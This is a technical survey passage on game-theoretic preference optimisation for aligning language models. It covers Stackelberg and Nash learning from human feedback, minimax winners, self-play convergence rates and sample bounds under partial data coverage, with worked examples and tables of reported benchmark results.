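The second player can also act on the labels. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*, study training with few labels, where a model ranks its own responses to produce more. These labels can be wrong, so a follower shifts the distribution of preferences to make the policy fit it as badly as possible. The Wasserstein distance between the shifted and the original distribution, which is the smallest average distance one has to move the data to turn one into the other, can be at most ρ. The leader solves

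max over π, min over P within ρ of the data, of the average under P of log σ(r_π(y⁺) − r_π(y⁻)),

where r_π is the reward that π implies in DPO.

The regret of the SGPO framework is at most 2 · L_R · ρ for every distribution within the allowed distance, where L_R limits how quickly implied rewards change between similar responses. This regret measures loss in the log-likelihood of preferences, not in return. In the example with a, b and c, the policy that gives c half the time fits the single label perfectly, so it has no regret on that label, but it earns only half the best possible return.

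DPO satisfies the same bound under the same assumptions. Moving the data by at most ρ changes any policy's log-likelihood by at most L_R · ρ, so the policy that best fits the original data is within 2 · L_R · ρ of the best policy's log-likelihood on the shifted data. Chu and colleagues also claim that DPO does much worse than SGPO when the shift is larger than 2ρ. Their proof applies SGPO's bound to distributions outside the allowed distance, where it does not hold, so the claimed advantage remains unproven.

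The practical algorithm, SSAPO, starts with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. Then, in each of three rounds, the policy ranks its own responses to new prompts, a solver finds the worst shift of the reward gaps r_π(y⁺) − r_π(y⁻), and the policy trains on the reweighted pairs. To make the solver practical, Chu and colleagues replace the loss with a few straight lines and split the data into groups of 100 pairs.

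These approximations may matter more than the game. If the gaps could take any value, the follower's best strategy would be to lower a tiny share of them by a very large amount. Lowering a gap by one unit raises the loss −log σ by at most 1, so the follower would add ρ to the loss of every policy, and the exact game would have the same solution as DPO.

The experiments directly test the adversary's effect by including ρ = 0, which removes it. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral-7B.

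| ρ | Win rate corrected for length | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 26.6% |
| 0.01 | 24.4% | 35.8% |
| 0.03 | 22.4% | 32.3% |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | 32.9% |
| 0.1 | 19.8% | 25.8% |

A moderate ρ improves the corrected win rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. This gain is probably real, because the rate varied by about 1 point when Chu and colleagues changed the initial 2,000 pairs. The uncorrected rate varied by 8 points, nearly as much as its largest gain. On MT-Bench, SSAPO scored 6.68 with Mistral-7B, below the 6.81 of DPO trained on the initial pairs alone. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 8.03, above the 7.86 of SPA, a method that also labels its own data but has no adversary.

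Adversarial Preference Optimization (P. Cheng et al., 2023) trains the language model and the reward model against each other. Chu and colleagues cite it among adversarial methods that often lack a formal guarantee of reaching an equilibrium and can cycle during training.

### Assumptions, bounds and cost

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and constants. All five methods use the Bradley-Terry model.

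| Method | Main further assumptions | Labels needed for an error of ε | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The data cover every policy that training could return | Can grow with the largest C_avg in the class | One training run |
| SPAC | Π can express r⋆ relative to every π_t; λ tuned to C_s | (C_s · κ + R)² / ε² | New responses and more training in each of T rounds |
| RPO | Convex reward class that contains r⋆ | ((1 + e^R)² · (C_r² + 1) + KL(π_tar, μ))² / ε² | One run with an added imitation term |
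| χPO | Π contains the best policy under the mixed penalty; β tuned to C_avg | C_avg · V² · e^(4R) / ε² | One run with a changed loss |
| SGPO | True preferences lie within ρ of the data; smooth implied rewards | No bound on sub-optimality | In SSAPO, new responses, a solver and more training in each round |

Ji and colleagues, who proposed SPAC, and Huang and colleagues, who proposed χPO, each present their method as the first to be both practical and provably sound with partial coverage. SPAC has a better bound when the reward has a simple structure, but it requires many rounds and a condition on every intermediate policy. χPO requires one run and one such condition, but its coverage coefficient can grow exponentially with response length.

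They also depend differently on the range of rewards. At R = 5, κ² is about 23,000, while V² · e^(4R) is at least 12 billion. Part of this gap may come from looser proofs, since κ is of order e^R and the exact two-stage calculation above depends on κ only through ε_r.

The tests of SPAC, RPO and SSAPO all use models from 2023 and 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters. They also rely heavily on GPT-4, which supplied UltraFeedback's labels and judged many of the results. A method can therefore do well in these tests by learning GPT-4's preferences, whether or not people share them.

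## A policy against another policy: preferences that no reward explains

The methods so far assume that some reward function explains the comparisons. Suppose that people compare three responses to a prompt and prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each response would need a reward 0.85 higher than the next, so A's reward would have to be 2.54 higher than itself. Changing the link function would not help, because the rewards would still have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

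Cycles can arise even if every person is consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then 67% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C, and 67% prefer C to A. No mix of consistent rankings can put all three figures above 67%, so a cycle with 70% at every step also needs some inconsistent judges, such as people who weigh different qualities in different pairs. Pásztor and colleagues cite studies that found cycles both in human feedback and in labels from language models.

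One can still fit a reward to the 70% cycle, but the result depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, A, B and C get equal rewards. If only 10% of the comparisons are between A and C, and the other two pairs make up 45% each, the fitted reward ranks A above B and B above C. It predicts that people prefer A to C 71% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. The policy that maximises this reward always answers A and loses to C 70% of the time. More labels do not correct the error. A confidence set does not either, because it shrinks around the wrong function.

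*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, this model learns the 70% for every pair that occurs, no matter how common the pair is. The results below assume that the learner knows these probabilities exactly.

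### The minimax winner

The payoff in the preference game is P(π ≻ π′), the probability that people prefer a response from the first player's policy π to one from the second player's policy π′.

The game is symmetric, since P(π ≻ π′) and P(π′ ≻ π) add up to 1. If v is the highest win rate the first player can guarantee, the second player can guarantee v too. By the minimax theorem, the two guarantees add up to 1, so v is 1/2. Some policy, usually a randomised one, therefore wins at least half the time against every rival. No policy can guarantee more, because it wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself.

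*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced this policy to machine learning as the von Neumann winner. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, had known of it since the 1960s, often as the minimax winner. If one response beats every other response, it is the only minimax winner. Unlike a winner under older definitions, a minimax winner also exists when no response beats all the others.

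In the 70% cycle, the minimax winner gives each response a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, it wins 50% of the time when it answers A, 30% when it answers B and 70% when it answers C, which averages to 50%.

For any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin by which the other two differ. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an uneven cycle:

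| Pair | Win rate of the first response | Margin over 50% | Response that the margin determines | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 20 points | C | 1/6 |
| B against C | 100% | 50 points | A | 5/12 |
| C against A | 100% | 50 points | B | 5/12 |

If A beats B only narrowly, C gets a low probability. C is in the mixture because it beats A, and less of it is needed when A's advantage over B is small.

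If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards are 0.42 for B, 0 for C and −0.42 for A. A policy that maximises them always answers B and loses to A 70% of the time. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference model, the policy answers A less often than C at every penalty weight, so it is never the minimax winner. Swamy and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but their proof assumes equal rewards for A and C, which is not the maximum-likelihood fit.

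Duplicate responses also affect the two solutions differently. Suppose the uneven cycle gains a fourth response, a copy of A. If every pair is again equally common, C now has the highest fitted reward because it beats both copies of A. The reward-maximising policy switches from B to C, even though C loses to B every time. The minimax winner changes only by splitting A's probability between the two copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this property crucial because a large policy class may contain many identical policies. A language model can also produce many near-copies of one answer.

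### One learner playing against itself

The standard way to find a minimax winner is to let two no-regret learners play each other. Dudík and colleagues do this with two copies of the same algorithm. For neural networks, this means training two models against each other, which takes twice the memory and is often unstable.

Swamy and colleagues prove that one learner is enough. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), rewards a policy in round t for beating the learner's current policy π_t. The proof starts with two copies of the learner that have the same initial policy. Because the game is symmetric, both copies face the same payoffs. They therefore make the same update, sharing random numbers if the algorithm uses any. The copies remain identical in every round, so the second is redundant.

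One can also derive the guarantee directly. In every round, the learner plays against itself and wins exactly half the time. If its average regret after T rounds is ε, no fixed rival would have won more than 1/2 + ε of the time against π₁ to π_T. Playing a random one of these policies is the same as playing their average, so

P(π′ ≻ average of π₁ to π_T) ≤ 1/2 + ε for every rival π′.

With exponential weights and three responses, about 5,500 rounds are enough to keep any rival from winning more than 51% of the time. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε², where ε is the margin allowed above 50% (here 0.01).

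Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate when one policy is clearly best. If that policy beats all others by a margin Δ, and the others beat one another by at most Δ, the error falls roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T. However, the bound is proportional to the number of policies, so it is weak for large policy classes.

### Win rates as rewards for trajectories

For problems with many steps, SPO compares whole trajectories. The reward of a trajectory is its average result against other trajectories from the current policy, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. The practical version repeats four steps.

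1. Run the current policy to generate a trajectory.
2. Compare it with a queue of 10 to 100 recent trajectories and compute its win rate.
3. Divide this number equally among the H steps of the trajectory. The total stays the same, so the best policy does too.
4. Update the policy with a standard algorithm, and replace the oldest trajectory in the queue with the new one.

The reward changes as the policy improves, so a trajectory that beats 90% of the queue early in training may beat only half of it later.

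The theoretical version keeps a separate no-regret learner for every possible history of an episode. With payoffs from −1 to 1, its average policy after T rounds has a duality gap of at most 8H√(log |𝒜| / T), where H is the number of steps in an episode and |𝒜| is the number of actions. For 10 steps and four actions, this bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 890,000 rounds. At that gap, no rival policy wins more than 52.5% of the time. The practical version uses neural networks and returns the single policy that does best in validation, so the bound does not cover it.

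Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a baseline that fits a reward model and keeps retraining it on new comparisons. Both methods could request labels from a program throughout training.

Two experiments tested SPO on intransitive preferences. In the first, which had three options, the program combined three groups whose pooled preferences formed a cycle. SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly for a range of group sizes, while the baseline usually settled on a single option. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane, and its final position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. Within a slice, positions further from the centre won. The minimax winner should spread over all directions at some distance from the centre. SPO matched this only on average over training, as the robot's final position moved round a circle.

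**Noise-free preferences based on a reward.** When the program always preferred the trajectory with the higher true return, SPO matched or beat the baseline, even though reward models are designed for this setting.

When the program flipped preference labels at random, SPO did about as well as the baseline on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's reward model, which averages out noise across many labels.

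**Non-Markovian preferences.** The program's preferences favored higher total reward, subject to a limit on the reward earned in the last quarter of the episode. A policy that earns reward at a constant rate and stays within this limit can earn at most four times the limit over the whole episode. SPO consistently earned more than that by collecting more reward early on, while the baseline often did not. The baseline's reward model scored single steps, so it could not represent a limit on part of an episode. A reward model that scored whole trajectories could have, because these preferences contain no cycle, so the test shows a weakness of the restricted model rather than of reward models in general.

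### Adding a reference model

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ),

where μ is the reference model and τ > 0 is the penalty weight. The penalty keeps both policies close to responses for which the preference model is likely to be accurate.

It also makes the equilibrium unique. Suppose two different policies both scored at least 1/2 against every policy. The objective is strictly concave in π, so their average would score more than 1/2 against every policy, including itself. But every policy scores exactly 1/2 against itself, so two such policies cannot exist.

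At the equilibrium π*, each response's probability satisfies

π*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ).

This resembles the formula for the best policy under a reward, with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against π*. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies π* as a quantal response equilibrium, an economic model in which players choose better options more often but not always.

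The penalty removes the 50% guarantee, because π* is optimal only when the rival is also penalized for moving away from μ. In the 70% cycle, suppose μ gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are about 58%, 17% and 25%, and a rival that always answers C beats this policy 58% of the time. The same rival beats μ 56% of the time, so training has made the policy slightly easier to beat. With τ = 0.01, the equilibrium probabilities are each close to a third, and no rival wins more than about 51% of the time.

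#### The Nash-MD update

Munos and colleagues compute the equilibrium with Nash-MD. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes exponential weights. Each round of the algorithm has two steps and uses a step size η.

1. Move the current policy towards the reference model: π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Increase the probability of responses that beat this mixture: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π̃_t)).

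Ordinary mirror descent also moves the policy towards μ, but it compares responses with the current policy π_t, while Nash-MD compares them with π̃_t. This change gives Nash-MD a convergence bound that doesn't depend on the smallest probability μ assigns to any response. That probability can be extremely small when responses are long, and it appears in a bound for a related mirror-descent method.

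The error of Nash-MD satisfies

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*, π_t) + 2η².

With a fixed step size, the first term shrinks by a constant factor per round, but the second leaves an error of up to 2η/τ. Munos and colleagues therefore reduce η over time, which bounds the divergence by 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T rounds. With τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 rounds. This ensures only that the policy's win rate against any rival is within about 7 percentage points of the equilibrium's.

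For neural networks, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with policy gradients. They trained models to summarise text and used a large language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The table shows how often each model's summaries beat those of a model trained with a conventional reward model. The mixing weight is the reference model's share in the opponent.

| Opponent during training | Mixing weight | Wins against the reward-trained model |
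|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0 | 48.9% |
| Mixture | 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Mixture | 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Mixture | 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Mixture | 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Mixture | 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Reference model | 1 | 14.8% |

The choice of training opponent matters. A policy trained only to beat the fixed reference model beats it 94% of the time but loses badly to the other trained models. The comparison with the reward-trained model is less informative because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. Munos and colleagues say that the experiment does not aim to show that one approach is better.

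### Why the latest policy matters

SPO's guarantee applies to the average of all its policies. Using that average requires storing every policy and picking one at random for each response. A language model with seven billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 rounds would take 14 terabytes. Averaging the parameters gives a single network, but its probabilities generally aren't the average of the policies' probabilities. Munos and colleagues also tested a moving average of parameters, Nash-EMA, as an approximation.

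An algorithm has last-iterate convergence if its latest policy approaches the equilibrium, so one can discard the earlier ones. Exponential weights lacks this property. In the 70% cycle, a policy that mostly answers A makes C attractive, C then makes B attractive, and B makes A attractive again. These swings grow. By Jensen's inequality, the KL divergence of the latest policy from the minimax winner rises every round unless the policy is already the winner. The average policy still converges because the swings cancel, as they did for the four-legged robot.

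#### Geometric convergence with the penalty

The KL penalty pulls the policy inwards and can stop the swings. *Extragradient* methods do this efficiently by taking a trial step, measuring the payoffs there, and using them for the actual update. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves that the latest policy of such a method converges geometrically (also called linear convergence) to the regularised equilibrium, meaning that a bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof covers policies with a separate parameter for each response, not neural networks.

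Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove geometric convergence for a version of mirror descent and show that the rate depends on how cyclic the preferences are. They start from a utility U(x, y) that is large when people prefer y to x, such as the log-odds of that preference, and measure the largest error that remains after approximating it by g(x) + f(y) with the best f and g. For log-odds, this error is zero if the Bradley-Terry model holds and 0.85 in the 70% cycle. Obtaining this rate requires setting the step size using the error, which is hard to compute for a large set of responses.

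When the error is small, the first iteration of a closely related algorithm nearly reproduces the reward-based solution, where each response's reward is its average utility against the reference model. The second iteration adds the main correction for cycles, so two iterations may provide most of the benefit if preferences are only slightly cyclic.

#### Linear convergence without the penalty

Geometric convergence to the regularised equilibrium doesn't remove the bias from the penalty. A smaller τ reduces the bias but slows convergence. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, therefore study a method without a penalty, optimistic multiplicative weights. It keeps a base policy and, in each round,

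1. takes a trial step from the base policy, assuming that the payoffs will be the same as in the last round;
2. computes the payoffs against the resulting trial policy;
3. updates the base policy with these payoffs.

Predicting the next payoffs dampens the swings. Chen and colleagues prove that, after a burn-in period, the latest policy converges to a minimax winner at a geometric rate. Earlier work had proved this only for games with a unique equilibrium, and with constants that could be exponentially worse.

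The theorem assumes that every response has a positive probability in some minimax winner. Both cycles above satisfy this, but a language model's possible responses do not, because most strings of tokens are gibberish that loses to any sensible answer. The burn-in bound also contains the factor |𝒴|²/p_min⁶, where |𝒴| is the number of responses and p_min is the smallest probability in the limiting winner. With 1,000 responses, p_min is at most 1/1,000, so this factor is at least 10²⁴. Chen and colleagues also cite a result showing that the latest policy of such methods can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in games with two actions. This is compatible with their theorem because the theorem's rate depends on constants that can be arbitrarily small.

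The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach an error of δ, leaving out constants. For Nash-MD, the error is the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium, and for SPO and optimistic multiplicative weights, it is the duality gap in the original game.

| Method | Equilibrium | Policy that converges | Rounds | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO with exponential weights | Original | Average | 1/δ² | None beyond exact preferences |
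| Nash-MD | Regularised | Latest | 1/δ | Step size shrinks over time |
| EGPO | Regularised | Latest | log(1/δ) | A separate parameter for each response |
| Mirror descent of Koriyama and Liang | Regularised | Latest | log(1/δ) | Step size matches the cyclic part of the preferences |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Latest | log(1/δ) after burn-in | Every response appears in some minimax winner |

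Chen and colleagues describe Nash-MD's convergence as linear, but Munos and colleagues prove the slower rate in the table. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes the convergence as polynomial. For EGPO to approach a minimax winner of the original game, τ has to shrink with δ, and Chen and colleagues put the number of rounds at about 1/δ.

### Letting the second policy see the answer

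In the preference game, both policies answer at the same time. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback, Pásztor and colleagues let a Follower see the Leader's response y before giving its own response y′. Without penalties, the game is

max over π, min over ω, of the average of P(y ≻ y′), with y from π(· | x) and y′ from ω(· | x, y).

Each player's objective can also include a KL penalty with its own weight. If both weights are positive and the reference model gives every response a positive probability, the solution is unique.

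In the 70% cycle, the Follower always picks the response that beats the Leader's, so the Leader wins only 30% of the time whatever it does. In the uneven cycle, the Leader always answers B, because it wins 30% of the time with B and never with A or C. Even a rival that can't see the Leader's response can exploit this fixed choice by always answering A. The Leader's policy is therefore more consistent than the minimax winner but lacks its 50% guarantee.

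The Follower is useful because it can improve an answer after training. In the Condorcet paradox with three equal groups, the minimax winner answers at random, so a user whose favourite is A gets it at least once in two attempts 56% of the time, and in three attempts 70% of the time. If the Leader gives the first answer at random and the Follower produces each later one, the figures are 67% and 100%, because the Follower moves round the cycle without repeating itself. A rule against repeating answers would do equally well in this small example. With many possible responses, the Follower's advantage would have to come from choosing good replacements.

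Pásztor and colleagues train both players with gradient steps, using a larger step size for the Follower so that it can keep up with the Leader. One network plays both roles. When it acts as the Follower, its prompt includes the Leader's answer and an instruction to improve that answer.

A model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated dialogues, and a preference model fitted to the same dataset scored the results. The Leader beat a model trained with Nash-MD 50.3% of the time, nearly a tie. The Follower's revisions beat the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time and Nash-MD's answers 59.4% of the time. The Follower also improved answers from models it had not seen in training. When it revised Nash-MD's answers, the revisions beat them 60.0% of the time. When the Nash-MD model revised its own answers, the revisions won only 49.3% of the time,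 so a second attempt alone does not explain the gain.

A larger test used a model with eight billion parameters. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, are again corrected for length. IFEval measures how accurately a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| Trained with DPO | 33.4% | 75.2% |
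| Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

The judge prefers the Follower's answers to the starting model's, but the Follower's answers follow instructions less accurately. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may be the cause. Their algorithm also lacks a last-iterate guarantee, since the known results apply to an average of its policies.

Koriyama and Liang likewise find it more natural to refine an answer in sequence than to have two policies answer at once. Their method, which has no Leader, starts with a response from the reference model and repeatedly replaces the current response x with a new one y, drawn with probability proportional to μ(y) · exp(U(x, y)). The distribution of responses converges geometrically, and faster when preferences are less cyclic.

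### What a 50% win rate leaves out

If every available response is bad, the minimax winner is bad too. Reward models have the same limitation, because comparisons do not determine the zero point of a reward. A minimax winner's win rate is at least 50% against any response, and it can be higher. In the 70% cycle, if people prefer each of A, B and C to a fourth response 90% of the time, the winner also beats that response 90% of the time.

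Win rates also fail to measure how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose one policy always has a return of 0, and another has a return of 3 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the risky policy wins 67% of the time, so it is the minimax winner even though its average return is 3.9 lower. Swamy and colleagues state that the minimax winner is the optimal policy whenever a reward function explains the preferences. This holds when a policy can choose its response or trajectory directly, but it can fail when outcomes are random.

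Munos and colleagues also note that maximising reward and maximising win rate can disagree even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, but they treat this as a drawback of rewards. The better objective depends on the use. Win rate is a reasonable measure if each user picks the better of two answers, but a poor one if rare failures do serious harm.

The 50% guarantee also does little for minorities. If 60% of people prefer X to Y and 40% prefer Y to X, the minimax winner always answers X, which leaves the 40% consistently unhappy. This contradicts Swamy and colleagues' argument that a minimax winner never leaves a significant part of the population in that position. Without a penalty, disagreement alone doesn't make the winner randomise. It randomises only if there is a cycle or an exact tie, and even with a tie between X and Y, always answering X is still a minimax winner.

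Even in a cycle, the minimax winner's probabilities need not reflect the sizes of the groups. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. By the formula of Pásztor and colleagues, the minimax winner answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, so the second-largest group gets its favourite, B, least often.

The main argument for the minimax winner over a reward model is that a reward model can treat minorities worse. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size, each of which cares about only one pair of responses. Their pooled preferences form a cycle. The reward-maximising policy always gives the same response, and a tiny change in the group sizes can switch it to another. The minimax winner gives each response about a third of the time and changes only gradually as the group sizes change. Swamy and colleagues add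 that if two populations have the same minimax winner, it is also a minimax winner for the combined population.

The KL penalty can preserve some minority responses. In the example with X and Y, with a uniform reference model and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy answers Y about 27% of the time. This share depends on τ and the reference model as well as on the size of the minority. If the reference model rarely answers Y, the equilibrium policy will answer Y even less often.

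Koriyama and Liang suggest that the worst-case objective may be too pessimistic, because a deployed model does not face an opponent that searches for the response most likely to beat it. Pásztor and colleagues address a related concern about individual users by letting them ask for revisions. In their example, every user eventually gets their favourite response, but they still have to recognise it and stop asking.

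## Sample bounds for games between policies

The convergence results for self-play assume that the learner knows exactly how often people prefer each response to every other one. In practice, the learner fits a preference function P̂ to n labelled comparisons, and a policy that is unbeatable under P̂ may lose often under the true preferences P.

### From preference errors to a duality gap

In games between policies, the duality gap takes the place of sub-optimality. It compares a policy with every possible rival:

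Gap(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The win rates of two opponents add up to 1, so the gap is twice the amount by which the strongest rival's win rate exceeds 50%. At a gap of 0.1, the strongest rival wins 55% of the time. A minimax winner has a gap of zero. SPO's bound uses payoffs from −1 to 1, which doubles the gap.

Suppose that P̂ is within ε of P for every pair of responses, and let π̂ be the minimax winner under P̂. For any rival π′,

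P(π′ ≻ π̂) ≤ P̂(π′ ≻ π̂) + ε ≤ 1/2 + ε,

so the gap is at most 2ε. If every estimated win rate is within 3 percentage points of the truth, no rival wins more than 53% of the time. But 1,000 responses form 499,500 pairs, and no dataset will cover them all well.

### What fixed data must cover

For games against a reward model, covering one target policy was enough. The analogous condition here, covering the equilibrium in which both players use the minimax winner, is too weak. The following game shows why. The data contain unlimited comparisons of A with C and of B with C, but none of A with B.

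| | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Unknown | 90% |
| B | Unknown | 50% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 50% |

People prefer A to B 80% of the time in world 1 and B to A 80% of the time in world 2, so the minimax winner always answers A in world 1 and B in world 2. At equilibrium, each response is compared only with itself, and its win rate is 50% in both worlds. If the labels cover only these comparisons, the learner can't tell the worlds apart. If it answers A with probability q and B otherwise, the strongest rival wins 80% − 30% · q of the time in world 1 and 50% + 30% · q in world 2. One of these is at least 65%, which leaves the learner with at most 35%, so the gap is at least 0.3 in that world, however many labels there are.

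A Bradley-Terry model would infer the missing comparison between A and B from their comparisons with C. It would score both 2.2 above C and predict a tie, which is wrong in both worlds. Under general preferences, the comparisons with C don't determine how A compares with B.

The data must therefore cover the equilibrium policy π* paired with every policy a rival might play, a condition called unilateral coverage. If A is the winner among responses A, B and C, the data must compare A with B and A with C, but need not compare B with C. For 100 responses with a single winner, this takes 99 pairs instead of 4,950. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) credit Cui and Du (2022) with proving that offline two-player zero-sum games require this condition.

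The coefficient C_uni measures how well the data cover comparisons between π* and other policies, with larger values meaning worse coverage. For a given pair of responses, any two candidate preference functions have a ratio, which is their squared disagreement on that pair divided by their average squared disagreement on the data. The largest such ratio bounds how much greater the squared error on that pair can be than the average squared error on the data. C_uni is the average of this largest ratio over pairs with one response from π* and the other from a second policy, where the second policy is chosen to maximize the average. If the win rate of each pair can vary independently and π* always answers A, C_uni is one over the share of the data held by the rarest comparison with A. If 1% of the labels compare A with B, C_uni is at least 100.

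With a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model μ can produce. If each pair of responses has its own win rate, C_uni is therefore finite only when the data include every pair. Rare responses count for less, but the reduction from 4,950 pairs to 99 no longer holds exactly. A preference function with few parameters can restore the reduction, because some comparisons then determine others.

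### Pessimism with fixed data

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) apply pessimism to the KL-penalised game in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method builds a low estimate P̲ that, with high probability, does not exceed the first player's true payoff. The first player then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case payoff under P̲ against any rival.

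As in FREEHAND's proof, the loss is at most the amount by which the low estimate understates the target policy's guaranteed payoff. The target here is π*, so the loss is at most

P(π* ≻ π′) − P̲(π* ≻ π′),

where π′ is the rival's best reply to π* under P̲. This reply depends on errors in the data, so nobody can name it in advance, and the data have to cover every deviation. Under unilateral coverage, the bound falls as 1/√n. The KL penalties cancel from this difference, so the argument does not get worse as the penalty weight τ shrinks.

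Pessimism can lead to surprising choices. Suppose A beat B in three of four comparisons, and A and B each beat C in 600 of 1,000. A is the fitted winner. The next table gives the lowest plausible win rates, based on 95% limits computed separately for each pair.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 28% | 57% |
| B | 2% | 50% | 57% |
| C | 37% | 37% | 50% |

Without a KL penalty, a pessimistic learner always answers C, which guarantees a win rate of 37%, compared with 28% for A and about 35% for the best mixture of A and B. It chooses C even though people clearly prefer both A and B, because the data give a precise estimate of how often C loses. If the fitted win rates are correct, C has a gap of 0.2 and A has none. The theorem allows this because four comparisons cover the deviation from A to B very poorly.

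The method also requires an oracle, which the analysis assumes can find the max-min policy under P̲ exactly. This is a convex-concave problem for a short list of responses, but no known procedure solves it exactly for a language model.

### Why a KL penalty allows a faster rate

Without the KL penalty, a tiny error in the estimated win rates can switch a rival's best reply from one response to another. The penalty limits this change because it is strongly convex. Moving away from a best reply by a total probability difference of d lowers the rival's penalized payoff by at least τd²/2. An error of ε in the win rates therefore moves the best reply by at most order ε/τ. The rival's gain from moving is at most order ε times that distance, or ε²/τ.

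The calculation can be made exact. Let Q(y) be the true win rate of response y against π̂, and Q̂(y) its estimate. A rival's best penalised score is, apart from a term that does not depend on the rival,

τ · log(average of exp(Q(y)/τ) over responses y from μ).

The learned policy π̂ is the best reply to itself under Q̂. To first order, replacing Q̂ by Q changes the rival's best score by the average of Q − Q̂ under π̂. It changes the score of π̂ against itself by exactly that average, so the first-order errors cancel. The remaining error is at most ε²/(2τ) for each player, or ε²/τ in total.

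With ε = 0.03 and τ = 0.1, the quadratic bound for the penalised game gives a gap of at most 0.009, while the linear bound of 2ε gives 0.06. The quadratic bound is smaller only if ε is below 2τ. The average squared error of a least-squares fit falls as 1/n, so the gap does too.

This faster rate applies when the goal is the penalised equilibrium itself, but it does not carry over to the original game. At the penalised equilibrium, a rival that always answers y can win up to 1/2 + τ · log(1/μ(y)) of the time, so reducing the original gap to a target g requires τ to be proportional to g. Keeping ε²/τ below g then requires ε to be proportional to g, and n grows at the usual rate of 1/g².

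### Fixed data without pessimism

Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm with two steps: fit the payoffs by least squares, then compute the equilibrium of the fitted game with its KL penalty. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and a class 𝒢 that contains the true payoff function, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

(1/τ + 1/τ³) · C_uni · log(|𝒢|/δ) / n.

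The factor 1/τ³ comes from assuming only unilateral coverage. The calculation above requires accurate win rates against the learned policy π̂, but unilateral coverage ensures accuracy only against π*. Zhang and colleagues therefore first show that the two policies are close: the total probability difference, summed over both players, is at most 2/τ times the largest error against π*. This step relies on the game being zero-sum, because the estimation errors that would multiply the distance between the policies on both sides then cancel. Squaring the distance contributes a factor of 1/τ², which multiplies the existing 1/τ to give 1/τ³.

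The new bound requires many samples when the penalty τ is small. If the pessimistic bound has its usual form, √(C_uni · log(|𝒢|/δ)/n), the new bound is smaller only once both are below about τ³, ignoring constants. At τ = 0.1, that means a gap below about 0.001. If τ has to shrink with the target gap g for the original game, the new bound requires n to grow as 1/g⁴, which is faster than the pessimistic bound requires.

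Another difference is that pessimism depends on the number of comparisons, while the KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model regardless of that number. In the example where A beat B in three of four comparisons, with a uniform reference model and τ = 0.1, the algorithm answers A about 70% of the time, B 10% and C 20%. It would do the same if A had beaten B in 750 of 1,000 comparisons.

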